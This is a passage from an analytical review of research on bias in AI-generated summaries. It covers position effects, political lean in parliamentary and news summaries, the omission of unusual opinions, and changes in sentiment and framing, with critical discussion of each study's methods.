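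The direction of the lean is more informative. The artificial summaries still counted as leaning toward the start in 81% of the longest conversations, while the models' summaries did so in close to 50%. But this measure is also rough, because the weight of a skipped sentence grows exponentially with its length. A skipped sentence that is five words longer counts about 150 times as much, so a single long sentence can decide the result.

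Even a perfect formula couldn't separate the effect of position from the effect of content here. That would take a swap test. Someone who calls a transport company usually states the problem first, and a good summary should include it. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the slight lean toward the end in the French calls, where callers get their answer.

### What happens when documents trade places

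Olabisi and Agrawal changed the order of whole groups of texts. Each of their 25 inputs held 90 tweets on one topic, with 30 each in African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. Seven models summarized the tweets in mixed order and then grouped by dialect, with each group first in turn. On average, the summaries were most similar to whichever group came first. The gap in similarity between the most and least similar groups was 0.09 to 0.14 for grouped tweets and 0.04 for mixed ones.

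Most of this comes from older models such as BART and Primera, which predate chatbots. With Claude 3 Opus, the newest model in the test, the gap stayed at 0.05 or 0.06 regardless of order, and the African-American tweets had the lowest similarity every time. In the swap test's terms, position had almost no effect on Claude's summaries, but side had a small, steady one. The effect of side could come from the summaries' use of standard English as much as from their content.

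Rahimi and colleagues ran a swap test on 500 random pairs of documents from each of three datasets. The table shows how many more source sentences a summary drew from a document when it came second instead of first. A negative number means the summary drew more sentences from the document when it came first.

| Model | News (CNN/DailyMail) | News (XSum) | Chats (SAMSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.74 | +0.60 | −0.01 |
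| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.35 | +0.20 | −0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.84 | +0.76 | +0.59 |
| Phi-3 | +0.47 | +0.12 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.38 | +0.23 | +0.33 |

All but the two values closest to zero are statistically significant. In 11 of the 15 comparisons the document gained from coming second, and in two it gained from coming first. These results are some of the clearest evidence that order matters, although Rahimi and colleagues set out to show that fears of position bias are exaggerated and call the effects modest. They emphasize that the models usually chose sentences from the same places within a document whatever the order, which supports their claim that models judge content sensibly. But side bias depends on how much each document contributes, and that did change with the order. GPT-3.5 drew on 4.03 sentences of a CNN/DailyMail article when it came first and 4.77 when it came second,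 or 18% more.

Rahimi and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction from Ma's. The results may not contradict each other, because the two experiments used different models and measures, and Rahimi and colleagues paired unrelated documents, which gave the models no disagreement to resolve. But a tester can't assume that a model favors the first text just because another model did.

The models in those tests are old by now. For *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) tested nine models that can process video, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both from 2026. Each model received two or four short videos at once and summarized each one separately. The researchers put each video in every position and measured how much of a human-written description each summary covered. For two videos, they measured the direction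 of the bias by subtracting the first video's coverage from the second's and dividing by the sum of the two.

Xu and colleagues found no general preference for first or last place. On pairs of short household videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +18%, meaning it covered the second video roughly 1.4 times as well as the first. GPT-5.4 scored −15% on the same kind of pair, in favor of the first video. Its weaker summaries had vaguer descriptions, such as one that mentioned a pit stop but not that the crew was changing the tires. On pairs of news videos, both models were within 0.3% of zero. With four household videos instead of two, both leaned only slightly toward later places, so the results with two videos didn't predict the results with four.

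Each of these figures is based on 27 groups of videos, so some of the swings are probably noise. The task is also easier than summarizing a dispute, because a model that writes a separate summary of each video can't easily drop one altogether. But nothing in the results indicates that order stopped mattering in 2026. Xu and colleagues suggest that better models may show larger gaps, because a model that includes few details anywhere can't include many fewer in the positions it handles worst.

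### Possible causes

The best evidence on causes comes from a much simpler task than summarizing. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. Models trained to repeat the whole list in any order tended to begin with the first words, while those trained to repeat only the last few words did best on words near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the start and end of the list better than the middle, which matches the mixture of skills their training rewarded. Ordinary training text may have a similar effect, since predicting the next word sometimes requires a fact from much earlier but often requires only the last few sentences.

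That explains the preference for the end better than the preference for the start, because repeating the whole list rewarded every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the preference for the start partly to how these models read. A typical language model reads from left to right, and each word can draw only on the words before it, so early words can influence everything that follows. An older type of network that also reads from left to right showed the same preference. T5, whose encoder reads the input in both directions, did not. These networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

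Salvatore and colleagues ran a more direct test by disrupting attention sinks. In many models, the first few tokens of the input act as sinks, attracting a large share of attention even when they carry little meaning. When the sinks were disrupted, the preference for the start disappeared and the models got worse at repeating the whole list, but their recall of the last few words didn't change. This is good evidence that attention sinks help cause the preference for the start, at least in small models that recall lists.

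Recalling a list of words is very different from summarizing two arguments, because a list has no claims or replies. The largest model in the study, which had the design of Llama 3.2 1B, recalled nearly every word regardless of its position, though it still tended to begin from either end of the list. That tendency could matter in a summary with a word limit, where the points the model writes first use up the space, but the study didn't test this.

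Training on news summaries may also contribute. Ravaut and colleagues note that popular collections of examples for training models to follow instructions include several news summarization datasets. In some of these, the human summaries draw mostly on the start of the article, and a model trained on them could learn to favor the start of other texts, even where that isn't appropriate. This explanation is plausible but untested. If training does shape the preference, that would help explain why models differ so much in which position they favor.

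### Two short cases and a long record

With only two statements, neither side as a whole can get lost in the middle. One comes first and the other last, and the outcome depends on which position the model favors. There is also less competition for space. The café owner and the roofer make 11 points between them, and a 200-word summary can mention nearly all of them whichever statement comes first. If the summary had to fit into one sentence, even a slight preference for the first statement could mean leaving out the owner's surveyor when her statement comes second.

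In a long record with many speakers, most of them appear in the middle, and the summary has to omit nearly everything they say. If speakers from the two sides alternate, a model that neglects the middle will neglect both sides about equally. But if one side presents all its witnesses before the other begins, a model that prefers early text will favor that side. Olabisi and Agrawal found this pattern in their test on tweets, where the gap between dialects was much larger when the tweets were grouped by dialect than when they were mixed.

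Evidence is mixed on whether longer summaries reduce the bias. Chhabra and colleagues found the strongest lead bias in summaries of one or two sentences. Xu and colleagues found the reverse in a test with four longer household videos. When they asked for two sentences per video, coverage of the middle videos was 2.3 percentage points lower than coverage of the first and last ones. With six sentences per video, the gap grew to 4.2 points because the extra sentences added more detail about the first and last videos than about the middle ones.

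Long records are also harder to test, since a swap test doesn't work when speakers reply to each other. The speaking order may reflect rank, as it can in the European Parliament. If early speakers get more of the summary, the reason may be their place in the order, their importance or that everyone after them responded to what they said.

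## Do models leave out more from some political camps and from minorities?

Models cover some political groups more fully than others, but they don't always favor the same camp. In summaries of European Parliament debates, several models kept more of what left-of-center politicians said. In summaries of American news, most of the models tested wrote text that a classifier rated as more right-leaning than left-leaning. Summaries of public consultations also include less of what people with unusual opinions said, though it is harder to say whether that is unfair.

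### Tracing each speaker through a summary

Cunningham and colleagues ran the most detailed study of political camps. They used 1,242 speeches by 708 politicians from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006. They chose debates this old because they needed official translations to compare languages, and the Parliament later stopped publishing them. Five models summarized the debates: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B. Each model summarized every debate with four methods, using each method on both the English translation and the original multilingual transcript, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

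Another model, Qwen3 30B, reconstructs each speaker's issues, positions, arguments and proposals from the summary alone. BERTScore then compares the reconstruction with the original speech. In the invented debate about doughnuts, a summary that omits Ringo gives Qwen3 nothing to reconstruct for him, so his score is zero. If the summary swaps John and Paul, the reconstruction has John calling doughnuts a waste of money, which matches his speech poorly. BERTScore measures recall (coverage) and precision (accuracy) separately, which distinguishes omission from misrepresentation.

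The method depends on Qwen3 reading the summaries correctly. Three experts rated 96% of its reconstructions for 30 speakers as accurate. Cunningham and colleagues also repeated the reconstruction of 147 speeches with three other models, and the scores from any two models correlated at 0.74 or higher.

### Speaking order and language

Speaking order mattered more than anything else in the study. Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's scores, with *x* running from 0 for the start of a debate to 1 for the end. For Claude Sonnet 4 with an ordinary prompt, the curve is:

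log(score / (1 − score)) = −0.174 − 4.410*x* + 3.311*x*²

This gives a score of 0.46 at the start, 0.17 in the middle and 0.22 at the end. The table shows the same calculation for all five models, first for an ordinary summary and then for a layered method that summarizes each speech separately before combining them.

| Model | Ordinary: start | Middle | End | Layered: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
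| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The Claude models favored early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma favored late ones and often ignored the middle of the debate completely. The paper says GPT-5 has no order bias, based on a plot, but its regression table shows a small, statistically significant decline for later speakers. The decline from 0.50 to 0.40 is mild compared with Claude Sonnet 4's, so GPT-5 is best described as weakly favoring early speakers.

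Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers didn't significantly flatten the curve for any model. With GPT-5, the instruction lowered scores throughout the debate, from 0.42 to 0.28 for a speaker in the middle. Perhaps GPT-5 responded by covering every speaker more briefly, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't look into this.

The layered method worked better. The model first fills in a short form for each speech, with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotes. It then writes one summary of all the positions, another of all the issues, and so on, and combines these into the final text. This made the curve flatter for every model. Some of the flattening came from lower scores for early speakers, which fell from 0.46 to 0.38 with Claude Sonnet 4.

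The small models needed the intermediate summaries. When Phi-4 went straight from the forms to the final text, the regression estimates were 0.55 for the last speaker and 0.08 for the middle speaker, which is more lopsided than the ordinary summary. Ravaut and colleagues had found that summarizing in stages produced worse summaries for most kinds of text. Cunningham and colleagues think their version succeeded because it divides debates by issue, position, argument and proposal instead of into arbitrary chunks. That is plausible, but they didn't try arbitrary chunks on the same debates.

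These results also help address the possibility, raised in the previous section, that early speakers get more space because they say more important things. The gap shrank under the layered method even though the speeches and their order were the same, so the ordinary method caused at least part of it. The layered method could also be hiding some real differences in importance, because it uses the same form to summarize every speech.

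The effect of language was smaller. Cunningham and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a rough measure of how much text in that language the models were trained on. Speakers of languages with fewer articles got lower scores, as the researchers had expected for the multilingual transcripts. But their scores were also lower when the model was given the official English translation, so how well the model handles the original language can't fully explain the difference.

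One possible cause is the translations, which often went through a third language and may have lost something. Another is the measurement. The researchers always compared the English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using a multilingual model that is weaker in less common languages. A perfect summary of an Estonian speech might therefore score lower than a perfect summary of an English one. The study can't separate these causes, so its evidence of language bias is much weaker than its evidence on order.

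### A lean to the left in Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues compared the seven party groups by estimating the score of a speaker from each group in the middle of a debate. Speakers from left-of-center parties scored higher in both Claude models' summaries. Phi-4's ordinary summaries showed no measurable difference between parties because they left out so many speakers from every group. Once the layered method had reduced the order bias, Phi-4's summaries showed the same lean to the left, so a tester who checked only the ordinary summaries might have called Phi-4 politically neutral.

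The difference was mainly in recall. The summaries included more of what left-of-center speakers said, but there was little sign that models misstated the other side's positions more often. However, Cunningham and colleagues set precision to 1 when a summary contained nothing about a speaker. This is reasonable, since a summary can't misquote someone it doesn't mention, but it gives many perfect precision scores to a party whose speakers are often left out, which could hide misrepresentation of those who are mentioned.

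The lean could also come from the speeches themselves. The comparison between parties adjusts for speaking order but not for how long or concrete a speech is. If left-of-center politicians made more specific proposals in these debates, a good summary would contain more of their content. A tester could check whether the party label alone changes coverage by giving the models invented speeches that are identical except for the speaker's party.

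### Losing the opposition to a proposal

A debate also has a side for the proposal and a side against it, and these don't always match left and right. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) examined this division in two European Parliament debates. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled which arguments supported or attacked each provision of the proposal, first in the transcript and then in summaries by a Claude Sonnet and a Claude Haiku model. Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, which supporting arguments raise toward 1 and attacks lower toward 0.

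Seven provisions sampled from the second debate had strengths of 0.47 to 0.60 in the transcript, which means they were contested. Their strengths ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 in Haiku's summary and from 0.52 to 0.90 in Sonnet's. One provision, which called for the EU to continue a program for better regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the transcript. Haiku's summary contained three arguments for it and one against, and the provision's strength rose to 0.89. Sonnet's contained five for and six against, and the strength was 0.54.

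Part of this shift comes from the formula. Each further argument on a side adds less to that side's total, so a long debate pulls every contested provision toward 0.5. Suppose each argument has a strength of 0.2 and bears directly on the provision. With 30 arguments for it and 15 against, the provision gets 0.52. If a summary keeps 4 for and 2 against, the ratio is the same, but the provision gets 0.62.

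The plain share of supporting arguments doesn't have this problem. In the second debate, it averaged 50% in the transcript, 52% in Sonnet's summary and 65% in Haiku's. In the first debate, the figures were 53%, 52% and 58%. Haiku seems to have dropped more of the opposing arguments, while Sonnet kept the overall balance. These results cover only two debates, and the labeler agreed with human annotators on 68% of a test set, so they are a reason to test for this bias elsewhere but can't yet show how common it is.

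### Left, center and right in the news

Huang and colleagues found a different pattern in 13 open models. They labeled each article left, center or right based on how a media-rating organization rated its publisher. To look for a built-in lean, they gave the models equal numbers of articles from each camp, in random order. A classifier trained on political articles then estimated how much of each summary was left, center or right. The researchers expected an unbiased model's summaries to be about 33% each.

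The last column of the table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the best-represented and least-represented camps in the study's main test on all 181 news events.

| Model | Left | Center | Right | Gap, all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41% | 21% | 38% | 54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30% | 7% | 63% | 59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 18% | 55% | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% | 58 |
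| Llama 3 1B | 31% | 20% | 50% | 57 |
| Llama 3 3B | 37% | 6% | 56% | 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 54% | 59 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% | 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 4% | 48% | 59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 8% | 48% | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 46% | 6% | 49% | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% | 50 |

Most Gemma models leaned strongly right, and the Llama models leaned right more moderately. Qwen was the most left-leaning family, as Huang and colleagues note, but three of its five models still wrote more right-leaning than left-leaning text. The 72B model wrote almost twice as much right-leaning text as left-leaning text. Every model wrote less centrist content than expected, and for most models it made up under 10%.

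The expected 33% is a questionable baseline because Huang and colleagues don't compare the classifier's labels for the summaries with its labels for the source articles. If the classifier rarely labels text as centrist, it would find little centrist text in the sources too, and a low centrist share in the summaries wouldn't show that the models had left anything out. The publisher labels add to the uncertainty, since a centrist newspaper can publish a partisan column.

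Differences between models are more trustworthy than the absolute figures, because all the models read the same articles and the same classifier labeled their output. Gemma 3 27B's 66% right-leaning text and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's 39% can't both accurately reflect the sources. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) also found differences between models. Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models were asked for neutral summaries of the same 1,018 centrist news reports. The summaries' similarity to left- and right-wing coverage of the same events differed significantly from model to model.

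Larger models weren't consistently fairer. Gemma 12B, Llama 1B and Qwen 72B had the smallest gaps between camps in their families. Huang and colleagues recommend medium-sized models, and Gemma 4B, Llama 8B and Qwen 32B did score best in their families on ratio fairness, which compares a summary with the mix of its sources. But Qwen 72B had the worst ratio fairness of all 13 models despite having the smallest gap in its family, so the best size depends on both the model family and the standard of fairness.

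The researchers also tried four prompts that asked for fairness in different ways. The effects varied between models, but in all three families the summaries mentioned fewer of the people and organizations in the sources with these prompts. Having the largest model in each family pick the fairest of several summaries gave mixed results too.

### Why the direction differs

The left lean in Parliament and the right lean in the news don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two studies measured different things. Cunningham and colleagues compared each politician's speech with what the summary credited to that politician. Huang and colleagues used a classifier to rate the lean of the finished text, without tracing any sentence to its source. A summary could include an equal number of points from every article and still seem right-leaning overall.

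An example from Huang and colleagues' paper shows how this could happen. Rudy Giuliani, then Donald Trump's lawyer, attacked the investigation into Russian interference. The researchers count sentences about his criticisms as right-leaning, but left-wing and centrist outlets also reported them. If many of the articles were about Republican politicians, an accurate summary of left-wing coverage could easily be counted as right-leaning.

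The models also differed, since the lean to the left appeared in Claude models and Phi-4, which Huang and colleagues didn't test. Both studies tested Gemma 3 4B, which leaned right on the news, but its parliamentary summaries left out too many speakers to show a party preference. European party groups also don't match the American left and right. Neither result therefore refutes the other or supports a general claim that AI summaries favor the left or the right.

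In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, collecting 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles. Each summary covered one article, so there was no opposing source to leave out. Another model rated the articles and summaries for their attitude to each political party.

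The browsers usually made partisan articles more neutral or left their slant unchanged. They toned down 41% of the articles that favored Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may reflect how journalists express praise and hostility in the source articles. For general ideological slant, the asymmetry appeared only in Edge, which toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones.

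About 95% of ideologically neutral articles stayed neutral when summarized, so models probably don't generally turn centrist reporting into partisan text. The loss of the center in Huang and colleagues' results may come from combining articles with opposing slants, or from the classifier the researchers used.

### Unusual opinions in public consultations

In a consultation, the people whose views a summary might leave out may not belong to any party. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings for testing AI summaries of public views. It contains 3,000 opinions written by people in the United States, with 300 people answering each of ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, health insurance, tipping and internet influencers.

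A separate group of 4,500 people then judged summaries of these opinions. Each person first wrote an opinion on the question and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- Representativeness, or how well it reflected the rater's own perspective
- Informativeness, or how much useful information it gave
- Neutrality, or how balanced it was
- Policy approval, or whether the rater would want policymakers to use it

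Existing language models matched these raters' judgments poorly, with correlations below 0.4. The researchers therefore trained a small model on the human ratings, which raised the average correlation to about 0.48. They then used this model to score summaries by 18 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, overall scores ranged from 0.55 for Qwen3 0.6B to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes got lower representativeness scores from every summarizer. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs (about two-thirds of a point on the raters' five-point scale) and about 0.02 on AI (less than a fifth of a point).

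People can be wrong about how common their views are, so the researchers also used software to find the 10% of responses that differed most from even their closest matches. These scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Across all ten questions, the average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across summarizers, so choosing a better model would hardly have reduced it.

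These gaps are for unusual opinions, and they don't show that summaries leave out more from the smaller camp. On tariffs, the software looked for unusual reasoning separately among supporters, opponents and undecided people. One response it picked out supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race. That reasoning is rare, but support for tariffs may not be. Self-described minorities included people who were unsure what tariffs would do, which is a common view. Fewer than 10% of the people in either group were also in the other, so the two results are about largely different people. A direct test would compare how much summaries leave out from supporters and opponents of tariffs, but the study doesn't report one.

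The order of the comments, however, had no clear effect. The researchers tracked scores through lists of 500 and 1,000 comments for two summarizers and found no consistent rise or fall. Although this test doesn't support a claim of order bias, the paper's introduction lists it among the findings, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence of it.

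### Bias or fair proportion?

A summary can fairly give a minority less space because it is small, but that doesn't justify all the gaps described above. The European Parliament study scored each speaker separately, so a party's size doesn't justify a higher average. Huang and colleagues gave their models equal numbers of left, center and right articles, so proportional summaries would have covered all three equally. Group size could justify only the gaps in DeliberationBank, where the overlooked opinions were rare or at least seemed rare to the people who held them.

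Even there, proportion justifies a short mention of the minority view more easily than leaving it out. Suppose the 1,000 residents in the earlier example were writing about a new bus route, with 900 in favor and 100 objecting. The objectors' proportional share of a 200-word summary is 20 words, which is enough for this 17-word sentence: "About one resident in ten objects that the new route would no longer stop at the hospital." The council would learn both what the objection is and how few residents share it.

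This stops working when the 100 objectors have 100 different reasons, because the summary has only a fifth of a word for each. The summarizer has to omit some opinions and needs a rule for choosing which. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) takes one from the theory of justified representation, which is about choosing a small set of positions to represent a large population. If a summary has room for *k* positions from *n* people, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar views is entitled to representation. With room for ten positions from 1,000 residents, 100 people who agree about the hospital qualify, but one person with a unique complaint doesn't.

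Once the sides are known, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* goes further by asking for an answer that people on each side approve of equally. This gives a small side more than its proportional share. The paper argues that minorities often have less power to begin with, and that people who didn't know which side they would be on would choose a rule that treats both the same. It accepts that equal approval isn't always the right goal. In the bus example, equal approval would be a poor guide to public opinion but a good way to write a leaflet that both groups could trust.

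The choice between these standards can change which system looks better. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of selecting reviews for a model to summarize, one that matches the spread of opinion among all reviewers and one that aims for variety. The matching method was ahead by 8 percentage points when AI judges considered how accurately the answers reflected the popularity of each view, but the two methods were about equal when the judges considered only whether all perspectives appeared.

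Counting people is also the wrong approach when one person knows something the others don't. If a single resident points out that a bridge on the new bus route is too weak for a bus, that comment matters more than the other 999. The DeliberationBank software would pick it out as unusual, and all 18 models tended to represent unusual comments less well.

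## Does the wording of a summary favor one side?

Wording can favor one side even when a summary covers both sides equally. AI summaries often change the tone of their source, usually toward neutral, and they often make tentative claims sound certain. There is much less evidence on whether their wording consistently helps one side of a dispute.

### The same points in different words

These two summaries of the roof dispute contain the same three points from the owner and the same three from the roofer:

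> The owner complains that the contract promised a watertight roof for five years. A surveyor she cites claims that the seams were badly sealed and the duct was dry. But the roofer, who has 22 years in the trade, points out that she had a duct cut through his finished roof and that the storm was the worst in ten years.

> The roofer blames the worst storm in ten years and a duct the owner installed, and mentions his 22 years in the trade. But the contract guaranteed a watertight roof for five years, the duct was dry, and an independent surveyor found badly sealed seams.

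The first summary favors the roofer and the second favors the owner. An argument count gives both the same score, and both would probably pass a faithfulness check.

Some of the difference comes from verbs such as "points out" and "claims." Labels matter too, since "an independent surveyor" sounds more reliable than "a surveyor she cites." The second summary also states that the duct was dry without attributing this to the surveyor, which presents one side's evidence as established fact.

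One summary ends with the roofer's argument and the other with the owner's. Because the final argument follows "but," it reads like an answer to everything before it. One side has to come last, so a summarizer can't avoid this effect in a single summary, though it can vary the order across many.

A summary can also drop a hedge, a word or phrase that makes a claim less certain. If the surveyor had written that the water "most likely" came through the seams, leaving out those two words would present an opinion as fact.

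### Changes in sentiment

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured how often summaries change the sentiment of their source. They used 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The summarizers were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini, which are all old by now, and the last three are also small. GPT-4o-mini then labeled every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change score is the share of summaries with a different label from their source:

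Framing change = (1/*n*) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

Here *n* is the number of summaries, and I is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match.

The average over the eight combinations of model and dataset was 21.86%. Phi-3 Mini raised the average by scoring 34.5% on the reviews, where the other three models scored 14.5% to 16%. On the interviews, all four scored between 21.9% and 26.2%. The table shows the direction of the changes, averaged over the four models.

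| Change from source to summary | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| Positive to neutral | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Neutral to negative | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Negative to positive | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Positive to negative | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| All changes | 23.8% | 20.0% |

About 63% of the changes were toward neutral, and fewer than 7% turned a positive text negative or the reverse. Reviews mostly lost praise, while interviews mostly lost criticism, although many neutral interviews also became negative.

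Some of these changes are probably grading errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its 8% error rate applied independently to sources and summaries, it would report a change in about 15% of pairs even when nothing had changed, which is about what three of the models scored on the reviews. The errors probably aren't independent, because a mixed review tends to produce a mixed summary that is mislabeled in the same way. The number of false changes is therefore likely smaller, but 21.86% is probably still too high.

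A summary can also change the sentiment of a text without favoring a side. For example, softening the insults from both parties to a dispute would count as a framing change but favor neither. A product review has one author and no opponent, but a dispute has at least two sides, and the overall tone of a summary doesn't show which one benefits. Both summaries of the roof dispute are about equally gloomy, so a grader might well label both negative.

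Alessa and colleagues also calculated a primacy score, which measures how often summaries favor the start of their source. They divided each source into thirds and counted the summaries whose similarity to the first third exceeded their similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. The average was 5.94%. The score doesn't count summaries that lean toward the middle by the same margin, so it can't distinguish a preference for the start from chance. But average similarity was highest for the first third in all eight combinations, which suggests a small preference.

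They then tested 18 remedies on the three small models, 15 for summaries and three for false answers about the news. None of the 15 reliably reduced changes in sentiment. On the product reviews, all 15 lowered Phi-3 Mini's score but raised Llama 3.2 3B's. Making negative words less likely during writing lowered Llama 3 8B's score on the reviews the most, but only from 14.5% to 13.6%. On the interviews, only a simple prompt to be unbiased, preserve the sentiment and cover the whole text helped all three models, by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points.

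The primacy score fell in only one of 90 tests, from 5.4% to 4.2%. In that test, Phi-3 Mini summarized the reviews using Mirostat decoding, which adjusts the randomness of word choice as the model writes. Giving each third of the source an equal share of the summary raised the average similarity between Llama 3 8B's review summaries and the whole source from 0.843 to 0.910. But the primacy score also rose, from 7.0% to 15.1%.

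These comparisons may not be entirely fair. Five prompts each raised the same model's similarity to the first third of the reviews from 0.855 to 0.909. Such a uniform increase suggests that the new summaries differed from the originals in some way besides the wording of the prompt, perhaps in length.

### Framing without a direction

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, count a summary as framed if it presents the event from a recognizable perspective, for example by assigning blame, using evaluative words or emphasizing some facts over others. In one example, a human-written summary reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary of the same article described "a growing scandal."

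Pastorino and Moosavi's dataset contains 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 mostly old systems, from BART to GPT-4. Three OpenAI models voted as a jury on whether each summary was framed. An expert in linguistics independently labeled 320 summaries, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. The experts and the jury agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.62). The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the jury had labeled as framed and in 16.3% of the others. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each "framed" vote as 0.778 and each "not framed" vote as 0.163, and averaged these values to get a framing rate.

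Human writers used framing in about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. Nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, used it more often than the human writers on political news, and many also did on health and science. Models fine-tuned on BBC summaries used framing less often than the same models without that training.

The comparison with human writers has two weaknesses. The experts labeled only AI summaries, so the correction for the jury's mistakes may not fit human-written ones. Framed texts were also longer, averaging 147 words compared with 83, and a longer text has more room for framing. Pastorino and Moosavi note that the link with length is weak, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

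More importantly for side bias, the labels don't show which party the framing helps. A summarizer that always favors the roofer can have the same framing rate as one that favors each party half the time, so a high framing rate is a reason to test for side bias but isn't evidence of it.

### Measuring the direction

To tell which side a summary's wording favors, a tester needs a comparison text from each side. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) had the models write these texts. They collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, health care, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models that are now old (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM 2) wrote three summaries of each article: one neutral, one aligned with the Democrats and one aligned with the Republicans. The partisan summaries used recognizably different words. On immigration,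 for example, "reform" was typical of the Democratic summaries, and "security" and "fence" were typical of the Republican ones.

The researchers trained one classifier to tell neutral summaries from Democratic ones and another to tell them from Republican ones. They then subtracted one accuracy from the other:

Polarization Index = accuracy (Democratic vs. neutral) − accuracy (Republican vs. neutral)

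A negative index means that the neutral summaries were harder to tell from the Democratic ones. The index was negative in 18 of 20 combinations of model and topic and averaged −2.83 percentage points. The lowest and highest values were both on guns, at −9.49 for PaLM 2 and +1.33 for Vicuna.

These are small differences between weak classifiers. The classifiers averaged about 55% accuracy on Democratic summaries and 58% on Republican ones, where guessing would give 50%. The index also depends on how strongly a model slants its text when asked to. If a model writes a mild Democratic version and an exaggerated Republican one, its neutral summaries will seem Democratic even if they are balanced.

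Newer models respond unevenly to requests for left-leaning and right-leaning summaries. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models for faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning summaries of 1,000 news articles. Gemini 3 Pro, which labeled the results, recognized 89% of GPT-5's left-leaning summaries but only about 60% of its right-leaning ones. For Grok 4, the figures were 95% and 83%. Gemini labeled most of the summaries it didn't recognize as centrist. If the left-leaning versions stand out more, the Polarization Index could make these models appear to lean right by default, even if their ordinary summaries are neutral.

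Kennedy and colleagues conclude that models drift toward the center, possibly because of cautious safety training, but their evidence from ordinary summaries is weak. Gemini gave 41% to 44% of the five commercial models' faithful summaries the same label as the source article. Its agreement score on a separate set of full articles implies that it matched only about 47% of those. Summarizing therefore seems to have removed little of the slant that Gemini could detect.

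In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, Perplexity Comet summarized one article as arguing that it is misleading to blame Trump for a problem. Microsoft Edge described the same article more mildly, as discussing whether Trump was responsible. Edge usually introduces its summaries as "clear, concise," but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones, which supports the idea that it tones down pro-Republican articles more.

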